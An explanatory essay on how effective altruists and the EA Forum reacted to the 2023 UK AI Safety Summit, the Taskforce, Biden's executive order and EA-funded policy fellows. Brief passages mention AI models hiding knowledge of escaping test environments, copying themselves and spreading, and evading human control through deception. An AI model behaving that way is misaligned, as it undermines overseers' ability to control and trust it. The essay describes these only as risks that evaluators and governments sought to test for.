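# The EA Forum on the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit and the influence of effective altruism on AI policy

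## Effective altruism, its Forum and the UK's AI Taskforce

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and its causes range from malaria to factory farming. By 2023, one of the largest was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many members thought advanced AI was its most likely source. That year, the British and American governments began to act on the same concern about AI, and reporters began to ask how much the movement had influenced them.

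Effective altruism's largest funder looks for problems that are large, tractable and neglected relative to their size, according to *Coefficient Giving* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Many members of the movement reason the same way, and these criteria help explain their focus on AI. Human extinction is as large as a problem can be, since it would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. AI risk also looked neglected. The investor Ian Hogarth reported in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), a Financial Times essay, that in 2021 the leading AI companies employed fewer than 100 researchers on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Tractability was harder to show, because nobody in 2023 could say with much confidence which research or laws would make such systems safe.

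Members argue about these things on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, where they post, comment and vote. Votes add up to a score called karma, and votes from users with more karma count for more. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth 6 points at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000. A score of 108 could therefore come from ordinary votes by 108 newcomers or strong votes by 12 users with 10,000 karma. The system came from LessWrong, a site about rationality and AI that shares many of the Forum's users. In *Poll*, an April 2025 Forum thread about the weighting, Toby Tremlett defended it on the ground that people with high karma mostly have good taste in posts. That may be true, but karma reflects what the site's regulars approve of, so it is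 weak evidence of what effective altruists in general think.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder linked to EA. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and "the effective altruism community" among the recipients. The funder has therefore supported both research on AI risk and the community in which many people first took that risk seriously.

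ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought AI risk to the attention of a public that had never heard of the Forum. In March 2023, more than 1,800 people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

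Forum members were delighted by the statement. Under *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the post that announced it, one praised "truly brilliant coalition-building". Another reported that the most common complaint on the technology site Hacker News was that the AI companies were attempting regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A member replied that most signatories were academics, to whom the charge hardly applies. Another commenter objected that professors, too, can sign a warning about extinction and so avoid changing anything about the nearer harms to which they contribute.

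### From industrial policy to AI safety

The UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, which Forum members came to welcome, began mainly as a project to build and adopt AI. Ministers announced it on 24 April 2023 in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. (Foundation models are general-purpose systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that companies train on large amounts of data.) The £100 million was to buy infrastructure and services for the public sector, build "sovereign" national capabilities and spread the technology through the economy. It was in addition to about £900 million for computing. The announcement also covered safety, mostly as a condition of public trust and therefore of adoption.

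The funding announcement drew little attention on the Forum. Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, thought the money was more likely to advance AI capabilities than to make them safe. The post received 10 karma. The only commenter, Greg Colbourn, thought the government had no appreciation of the catastrophic risk, but was reassured that the sum was too small to make Britain a major player.

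A month later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023). Panickssery (2023) shared the passage on the Forum in *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*, which reached 44 karma. One commenter was pleased to see political talk of catastrophe move beyond climate change. The other, Spencer Becker-Kahn, objected that the quotation marks in the title made the words look like Sunak's own, when the statement did not quote him as saying them.

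Becker-Kahn was right, because the phrase is the last item in a list, in an agreed summary of a conversation among several people. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* also overread the statement, as some on the Forum had, by treating it as the Prime Minister's first public acknowledgement of an existential threat. It is fair to conclude that the subject had become acceptable to mention in Downing Street, but the statement does not show how much weight Sunak gave it.

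On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth would chair the Taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The funding was still £100 million, but the emphasis had shifted towards safety research, which the Taskforce would carry out ahead of a global summit that autumn. It would also inform work on international "guardrails" such as shared security standards. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic, which had the freedom to make decisions quickly.

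Hogarth had set out his views in the *Financial Times* two months earlier. By his own account he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, and he had signed the pause letter. He feared that "God-like AI", his name for a superintelligent system that learns and develops without supervision, could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". As a thought experiment, he proposed the Island, a single highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where experts could try to build such systems. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could leave for commercial use until its makers had proved it safe. He also thought AI's present harms deserved equal urgency. A Forum user had already posted a link to the essay, which they thought "got a lot of things right". Hogarth predicted in it that only a catastrophe was likely to wake governments up, but the UK government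 appointed him to lead its Taskforce without one.

He wrote there that he was also a small shareholder in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his team would examine. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out how his interests were managed. Four of his holdings fell within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their June 2023 price, so that he gained nothing from later events, and arranged to take no personal profit from the fourth. He had to stay out of procurement decisions about companies he had an interest in and keep what he learned in office from his outside businesses. He could keep working at his venture capital fund, Plural, if he stood aside from its decisions on companies within the Taskforce's scope. These terms were fairly strict,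 but outsiders could not check them at the time. When a House of Lords committee asked about them, the department's top official, Munby (2023), summarised the approach but withheld the signed agreement as commercially sensitive.

### The call for recruits

On the morning of the announcement, ojorgensen (2023) told the Forum in *UK Foundation Model Task Force - Expression of Interest* that Hogarth "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously" and quoted his appeal for AI specialists and safety researchers to come forward. The post linked to a short form on which applicants had to name the most important technical projects for the government in the next few months and say what they would do to drive them. ojorgensen said they had no connection with Hogarth or the Taskforce.

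The post reached 111 karma, compared with 10 for the April one. In the eight weeks between them, the person in charge and the stated purpose had changed, though the budget had not, and Forum readers could now apply to join.

Less than seven hours after the post went up, Matt Clifford replied with a corrected link to the form. Clifford then chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and was advising the Prime Minister on setting up the Taskforce. (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that he gave up the agency chair in September 2026 after an MP questioned his move to Anthropic.) His reply shows that someone close to the Prime Minister's AI policy knew the Forum was passing on the call and wanted its readers to reach the form, though one should not make too much of a corrected link.

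The Taskforce was received just as warmly outside the EA Forum. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, told LessWrong readers that it was aimed at extinction risk itself and was mainly short of people. He urged anyone qualified to apply, and thought that no government would try again if this attempt failed.

By October some of the enthusiasm had faded. McKernon (2023), in *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, also on LessWrong, reviewed the Taskforce's report and the summit plans. He thought it a shame that the plans mentioned misuse and "loss of control" but not existential risk. He strongly disagreed with critics, Politico among them, who accused the government of caring about little besides existential risk. He also asked readers: "In what direction should we try to steer the taskforce?" The question was probably innocent, since any interest group might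 ask it about a new public body, but it would not have sounded so to someone who already suspected the movement of steering British policy. On the Forum itself, Schmidt (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit tomorrow*, still counted the Taskforce among the reasons to hope that humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe.

### Measuring models or stopping them

The most detailed advice to the Taskforce appeared outside the Forum, and two of the advisers had an obvious interest. Clark wrote *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* in a personal capacity while on leave from Anthropic. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published its own list of advice in July. Hogarth had invested in both Anthropic and Conjecture.

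Clark wanted a team that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Its first priority would be the ability to run and question any such model. Next came tests for misuse, where officials could draw on classified information, and for alignment, for instance whether a model hides what it knows about escaping its test environment. Grants were the last priority. The posts on Clark's staffing list add up to 15 to 20 people, none of whom would train a large model. Clark argued that a government that cannot examine the technology must believe what companies tell it, and expected companies, by default, to "do mass regulatory capture". Clark worked for one of those companies, Anthropic, so the warning is either unusually candid or a reason to look more closely at the proposed remedy. The plan would have left Anthropic free to build what it liked, subject to inspection.

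Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) argued that testing cannot certify a model as safe, because evaluators find only the abilities that their prompts happen to bring out. It added that merely blocking the release of a model that fails a test does not prevent someone from stealing it, leaking it or using it inside the company. Conjecture therefore wanted power to halt training runs and two limits on the computation used in them. Runs above the lower limit would face audits and close monitoring, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. Conjecture also proposed an international laboratory along the lines of Hogarth's Island and a questionnaire asking companies how likely they thought their products were to cause human extinction.

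Clark ranked new regulation well below testing and warned that proposing it is a good way to make enemies inside government. Conjecture thought tests without the power to stop a training run had "no teeth". The Taskforce's approach matched Clark's, whether or not his essay influenced it. It examined models, but its access depended on the companies' consent and was uncertain at first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access", but when TIME asked two months later what the government had actually obtained, Hogarth declined to give details (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023). He also said the team would prioritize nearer-term dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and pathogen design.

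### Eleven weeks

The Taskforce adopted the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth wrote in the report that when he arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. The team now had more than 50 years of experience between them, he wrote, and by that measure state capacity had grown by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks.

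The arithmetic is correct, and the increase is roughly seventeenfold. But the measure is generous, because it adds up years on CVs and because almost any hiring looks dramatic from a base of one person. Hogarth gave no headcount. The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a firmer figure for the following spring, when the body, by then renamed again, had more than 30 technical researchers. That is real growth for a government department offering public-sector pay.

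Some of the recruits had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind. Others came from the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research, non-profit or university groups in a field that Open Philanthropy funded. The outside organisations the Taskforce would work with included Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and spread. Paul Christiano, co-founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board.

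This was good news for readers who cared about state capacity. Companies had been "marking their own homework", as Hogarth put it, and officials could now hire people able to check the companies' work. Christiano's fellow advisers included the director of GCHQ (the British signals intelligence agency) and a deputy national security adviser. The team's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office. The Taskforce's spending went through ordinary Treasury controls, and ministers answered for it in Parliament. Its partners included Trail of Bits, a commercial security firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to study AI's effects on society.

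Someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fringe idea would read the same list differently. A philanthropy had spent years funding a small field whose members largely shared one view of the danger. When the government wanted experts on that danger, it went to that field because there was hardly anywhere else to go, and the experts then helped decide what it should examine. Hogarth told TIME of "a community of researchers who've been waiting" for such public service, and a suspicious reader will wonder which community he meant. All this could happen without a conspiracy, and a job at Redwood does not make anyone an effective altruist. But a department that hires from a field takes on its priorities as well as its skills. It is hard to judge from the progress report how far that happened here, because Hogarth listed the former employers but not how many people came from each.

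## The Bletchley Park summit and the US executive order

Between 26 October and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak gave a speech on the dangers of AI, President Biden signed an order that made companies report their largest models, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Seven AI companies also published safety policies at the British government's request. Forum members posted the speech, the order and the declaration on the day each came out.

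### Sunak's speech

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October. *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* (Häberli, 2023) gave Forum readers the full transcript with passages highlighted. Sunak discussed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child abuse before turning to the danger Forum readers cared about most, that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then read out the one-sentence extinction statement that Forum members had celebrated in May, but played down the risk, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over it now and that some experts thought it would never happen.

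In May, Forum readers had disagreed about whether "existential threats" were Sunak's words, but this time he plainly spoke for himself. He argued that however unlikely the risk, the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a duty to respond, especially when the developers themselves were giving the warning. This argument would have been familiar to Forum readers, since effective altruists reason the same way about extinction. Insurers and defence planners also reason this way, so the resemblance is not much evidence that he got the argument from effective altruists.

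His proposals were milder than his warnings. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because he favoured innovation by default and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government would first learn more through a new AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. The institute turned out to be the Taskforce renamed. He would also propose an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and he defended his decision to invite China to the summit. Much of the rest was about growth, including promises of almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and a further £100 million for AI in medicine, the same amount the Taskforce had received.

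Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework, but without a law his examiners would still need the companies' consent, as the Taskforce did. Journalists pressed him on this and related points, and a Forum user posted a list of their questions collected by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. ITV asked why Britain should not slow AI down if the risks were so large. Sky asked whether he would back a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, and the *i* newspaper asked whether there would be a bill. The Observatory was thrilled with the speech and called it "the first real recognition of existential risk by a world leader".

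Commenters on the Forum were gentler. Sebastian Schmidt found the statements "moderately strong and reasonable" but wondered how the institute could be the world's first when others already worked on AI safety. Häberli replied that Sunak probably meant the first government one. One user posted a summary by the chatbot Claude 2, and another wrote only, "Well, this is our moment." The refusal to regulate came up in the thread only through the journalists' questions.

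### The executive order

Biden's order of 30 October was longer and more forceful than anything Sunak had announced. Its central rule on AI safety relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "potential dual-use foundation model". The company would have to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people look for dangerous behaviour.

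The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines such a model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model meets the definition even if its maker has added safeguards. The third example describes the loss of control that people on the Forum had feared and discussed for years.

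Danger is hard to measure before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could set its own criteria. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report computing clusters if the machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could together in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

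A cluster working at the full 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. It would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40% the larger run would take about 29 days. Under the cluster rule, officials would therefore have known who could train a reportable model within weeks, even those who had announced no plan to do so.

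The order gave no one the power to stop a training run based on these reports. The Center for AI Safety told Forum readers in its newsletter that companies would not have to adopt effective safety practices, but that the White House would at least see what they were doing. The newsletter also highlighted requirements that foreign customers verify their identity when renting computing power from American cloud companies, and that federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. The reporting rule was short-lived because the next administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

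Tristan Williams posted the news on the Forum and called the order "perhaps the most sweeping action taken by government on AI yet". Working at first from the press release, Williams listed five of the order's measures under existential risk (the reports to government, testing standards, DNA screening, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses, and international cooperation). A second list had ten measures on other issues, such as fraud, discrimination by landlords, sentencing, jobs and privacy. Williams left out the measures meant to promote AI. By their count, these made up 7 of the 26 proposals, and another 2 mixed promotion and safety.

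The sorting helped readers in a hurry, but it reflected the Forum's interests more than the White House's. Biden's opening paragraph listed fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and threats to national security as the dangers of irresponsible use, and did not mention extinction. Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, international cooperation was meant to spread AI's benefits as well as manage its risks.

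The comments were mostly practical. One commenter supplied the text of the reporting rule once the full order was out. Another was glad to see "how concrete and serious the US is now" and took the rule to cover all models more powerful than GPT-4. This slightly overstated the rule's reach, because the threshold was well above the computing power used for GPT-4 and a somewhat better model could have fallen below it. Someone asked whether journalists or rivals could obtain the companies' reports through freedom of information requests, and got the reply that the government would probably keep them exempt. Nobody asked whether 10²⁶ was the right number or who had helped to write the rule. The second question became awkward when Politico reported on the part played by RAND, a think tank.

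### The companies' safety policies

On 27 October, between the speech and the order, the British government published 42 recommended safety practices in nine categories, along with the policies it had requested from the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, brought together by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, quickly compared the two in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen scorers gave each of six companies 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it "maybe" met and 0 for a failure, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind with 75%.

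These percentages look more exact than they are. A company that "maybe" met every practice would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta's 48%, and Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI was about one point out of 84. Some criteria were also loose. Every company passed "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that the government should tighten the wording. The practices that no company met are more informative, such as preparing to withdraw a model rapidly if people misused it in the worst ways. Anthropic gained most from its responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. None of the other companies had yet published one.

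Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety group, posted a much harsher review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, on the Forum late on 31 October, the night before the summit. Soares thought most of the government's requests were fine. Sharing information with governments and securing model weights were both "clearly good", though Soares wanted the government to add that the world could not survive the open release of ever more capable models. Soares also thought that labelling AI-generated material would be good practice at tracking down violations, and that testing was harmless and perhaps useful, mainly because it might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner.

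Soares objected to the name of the first category, "responsible capability scaling", arguing that nobody could responsibly build more capable systems. The request for research on AI's risks also struck Soares as "somewhat off-key" because it implied that companies would notice problems and fix them as they went, whereas Soares expected them to find that they had to abandon the whole approach.

Soares thought the most important omission was independent risk assessment. He wanted governments to appoint a panel of actuaries to estimate how much danger each company created, since every company will say that it is being careful. In principle, the company would then pay the people it endangered something like an insurance premium. Soares also wanted limits on computing power, central monitoring of chips and an indefinite halt to the development of better chips. He thought governments also needed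 a plan for when a leading company's tests show that it cannot safely continue and smaller groups are close behind.

This last point is good even for readers who think Soares is far too pessimistic. A promise to stop does little good if a competitor can carry on, and neither the government's requests nor the companies' answers dealt with that. The idea of using actuaries is less convincing, because an actuary normally prices a risk from a record of past losses, and nobody has such a record for human extinction.

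Soares's colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, supplied a second ranking.

| Company | Score from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Soares's rank | Gray's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | 1= |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 | 1= |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 6 | 6 |

The rankings agree closely, with OpenAI the main exception. The Leverhulme group marked it down because its scaling policy was unfinished. Gray gave it credit for admitting that existing methods of controlling AI would fail for systems much smarter than people. Soares put Microsoft above Google DeepMind until Gray pointed out that DeepMind had mentioned bioweapons and Microsoft had not.

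Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues asked whether companies met the government's standard, and Anthropic scored a B on their scale. Soares instead asked whether the policies were any good, and would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". Gray doubted that the documents could settle much on either question. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another $20,000, and it is hard to know what to conclude from that. In a comment under the Forum post, Gray also discussed Inflection, a late addition that neither review had covered. Inflection planned AI companions built on research in psychology, and Gray thought such systems were at high risk of evading oversight and going rogue.

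### The declaration

The summit opened on 1 November with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined a year later. The countries singled out "frontier" AI and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

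The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies while accepting that these would differ, and to meet again in 2024. They set no limit on any model, created no regulator, agreed no penalties, and did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". A paragraph on privacy, bias and fairness came before the one on frontier models, so governments with quite different worries could all sign. Fortune (2023) thought the declaration was a fair snapshot of what the signatories understood about AI, but not a game changer. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called it an important step forward.

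Hauke Hillebrandt posted the text on the Forum, where it drew three comments. One commenter rated the wording of the paragraph on frontier risk "maybe B+", slightly better than they had expected. They noted that it did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover or everyone dying, thought the number and importance of the signatories were very good, and hoped for later agreements "with teeth". I largely agree, though a B+ for wording is a low bar for a summit.

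The other two comments were about Australia. The first commenter was relieved that it had signed, because Australian officials had until recently laughed at the idea of catastrophic risk. The commenter said that the responsible minister, Ed Husic, had dismissed it in a newspaper article in June, and that in August an adviser had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. The commenter would "like to think" that local advocates, who had organised an appeal from Australian experts and more than 70 submissions to a government consultation, had helped to change this. The second commenter agreed that Australia might otherwise have held up international work. They said it was "obviously hard to calculate the counterfactual", but thought it "certain" that the advocates had helped normalise the subject among senior decision-makers.

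Australia's signature doesn't justify that much confidence. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed to the declaration, so Australia did the same as every other country there, whether or not that country had an advocacy movement at home. Its close allies Britain and the United States had also signed. Husic's announcement, *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, described the decision in general terms, as support for "safe, ethical and responsible" AI. The more modest half of the claim, that the advocates changed how officials talked, may well be true, but showing it would require evidence from the officials themselves, such as a consultation report that took up the submissions' arguments.

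On 2 November a smaller group of governments and companies went further than the declaration. They agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release, and the companies promised to support "appropriate" independent evaluation. Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science. The UK government also listed bolder ideas that participants left for later summits: requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, having officials test models during training, and turning voluntary promises into law. The first is close to what Ian Hogarth had proposed for his "Island" in April, so at least one idea from the more worried side of the debate came up at the summit.

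### What members argued about

Readers can use the Forum's archive to compare the attention these events received with that given to the week's arguments about pausing AI and about scaling policies. The figures below come from copies of the EA Forum (2023) archive for late October and early November, both saved on 14 June 2026. The three posts from 24 and 25 October come from a copy saved on 5 April 2026.

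| Post | Date in 2023 | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams on the executive order | 30 October | 143 | 8 |
| Häberli on Sunak's speech | 26 October | 112 | 6 |
| Hillebrandt on the declaration | 1 November | 60 | 3 |
| Soares on the company policies | 31 October | 42 | 3 |
| Center for AI Safety newsletter | 31 October | 21 | 0 |
| Schmidt on the coming summit | 31 October | 17 | 2 |
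| Paul Christiano on scaling policies and regulation | 24 October | 191 | 5 |
| Holden Karnofsky on pausing and scaling policies | 27 October | 150 | 22 |
| Matthew Barnett on society's response to AI risk | 1 November | 116 | 17 |
| Charlie Harrison on whether activism can stop a technology | 27 October | 80 | 25 |
| simeon_c against scaling policies | 25 October | 42 | 1 |
| Connor Leahy, "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" | 25 October | −5 | 15 |

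The first six posts, on the official events, drew 22 comments in total, at least three of which were summaries written by software. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew as many with one post, and Harrison drew more. On the day of the executive order, a post about how many animals die to make shrimp paste also received 22 comments, while the post about the order received 8 but got more karma.

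So members approved of what the governments had done but hardly debated it. The pattern has exceptions, since Christiano's post had the highest karma in the table but only five comments, and simeon_c's long attack on scaling policies got one. Some of the silence may be because a transcript contains less to dispute than an argument does, and because some of these authors also posted on LessWrong, where part of the discussion presumably took place. Still, Forum members mostly did not dispute even the debatable points in the order and the speech, such as the choice of threshold and the decision not to legislate.

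They paid even less attention to the follow-up. No post title in the archive for 1 to 5 November mentions the summit's testing agreement. On 2 November Chris Leong posted a notice of an upcoming chance to give feedback on "dual-use foundation models", the category the order had just created. It received 5 karma and no comments. These threads don't show effective altruists shaping the details of American policy that autumn, though they may have done so elsewhere.

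## Politico's reports on EA money and staff, and the Forum's replies

Journalists had been asking about effective altruism's influence on policy since the spring, though nobody in the Forum's thread on the executive order asked who had helped to write it. The first of their articles, *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023), focused more on the Labour Party than on AI. Published on the left-wing site Novara Media, it reported that Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary, had received £30,000 for a policy adviser from a new group called Labour for the Long Term. The group would not name its donors and denied any alignment with EA. A parliamentary group on future generations had received £242,000 from donors who included Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. An unnamed source in the Cabinet Office described a "revolving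 door" between the civil service and research centres that EA donors had funded.

Tiratelli, who had followed effective altruism's advice to give away 10% since 2014, complained that effective altruists kept choosing "neoliberal" remedies, especially for housing. The sums are specific enough to check, but the claim of a revolving door relies on one official's word. Novara also had to correct the article within a fortnight for claiming that other EA leaders knew about the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire and EA donor whose business collapsed in November 2022. Time had reported only that people warned those leaders about unethical behaviour.

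Politico turned the story towards AI on 14 September, when Laurie Clarke published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". McKernon answered Politico and other critics on LessWrong the next month. On 30 October, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) took a similar line and raised questions about who sat on the Taskforce and whether public money was serving private interests. Ian Hogarth's agreement about his AI holdings answers much of the second question.

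### How the money reached an office

On 13 October, Politico published the article that Forum members argued about, Brendan Bordelon's "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". It described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains technology specialists and places them in government offices and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), in Fortune, summarised the article as finding that Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was "covertly" wielding influence by paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows.

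The payments are not in dispute. The programme was originally Open Philanthropy's own, and the organisation advertised in 2021 for applicants with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. According to the advertisement, congressional fellows would help with work such as "drafting legislation". In January 2022 Open Philanthropy provided $2,869,940 for the first group of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including running costs and grants to some of the host organisations. Two fellows went to the Senate, three to federal departments and agencies, and ten to think tanks and similar groups, such as the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The placements were a useful foothold in Washington, but with only two fellows in the Senate they fell far short of control.

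Remco Zwetsloot, who had run the programme from the start, then turned it into a separate organisation, Horizon. He explained how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to offices that might want them. If both sides agree, the fellow works there full time for a year or two, and Horizon pays the salary with its donors' money, so the office doesn't have to. Most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000.

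For federal agencies, the legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the Act in a letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). It allows universities and certain non-profits to lend their employees to agencies and keep paying them. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. The route into Congress seems to have been different, since the 2021 advertisement described congressional fellows going through an unnamed "institutional partner" with its own training and placement scheme.

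The word "covertly" is therefore unfair to Open Philanthropy, which recruited publicly under its own name. It fits the agencies better, because outsiders could not look up how many borrowed staff they had or who was paying for them.

Horizon's first grant was also small compared with what the same donors gave to two think tanks. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the $55 million that launched CSET, where Zwetsloot had worked before Horizon. CSET later received another $42 million to fund it through 2025. RAND, a much older think tank that advises the US government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

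| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, to launch it | January 2019 | $55 million |
| CSET, to continue | by 2021 | $42 million |
| First group of fellows | January 2022 | $2.9 million |
| RAND, technology policy | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, technology policy and China studies | October 2023 | $10.5 million |

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts as he chose. He had founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $14 million for biosecurity work.

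### Whose interests the fellows served

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, alleged a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws that govern it. The Washington Examiner quoted Stretton in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025).

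Stretton put it too strongly. Some fellows had come straight from big AI companies, but a charity paid them once they were in Washington. The charity's link to the industry is through its donors and leaders. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but the grant bought no shares because OpenAI was still purely a non-profit. Zwetsloot later worked for OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. The connection with Anthropic is more serious. Moskovitz was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

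Zwetsloot replied that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. Some fellows who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of their former employers. Horizon has also denied that it screens applicants for ideology.

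This is hard to accept fully for the first year. The programme bore Open Philanthropy's name, and Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly. It also wanted people who were interested in its priorities. Such a preference is not an ideological test, but a programme that recruits people who already care about the long-term effects of AI has less need to influence their views.

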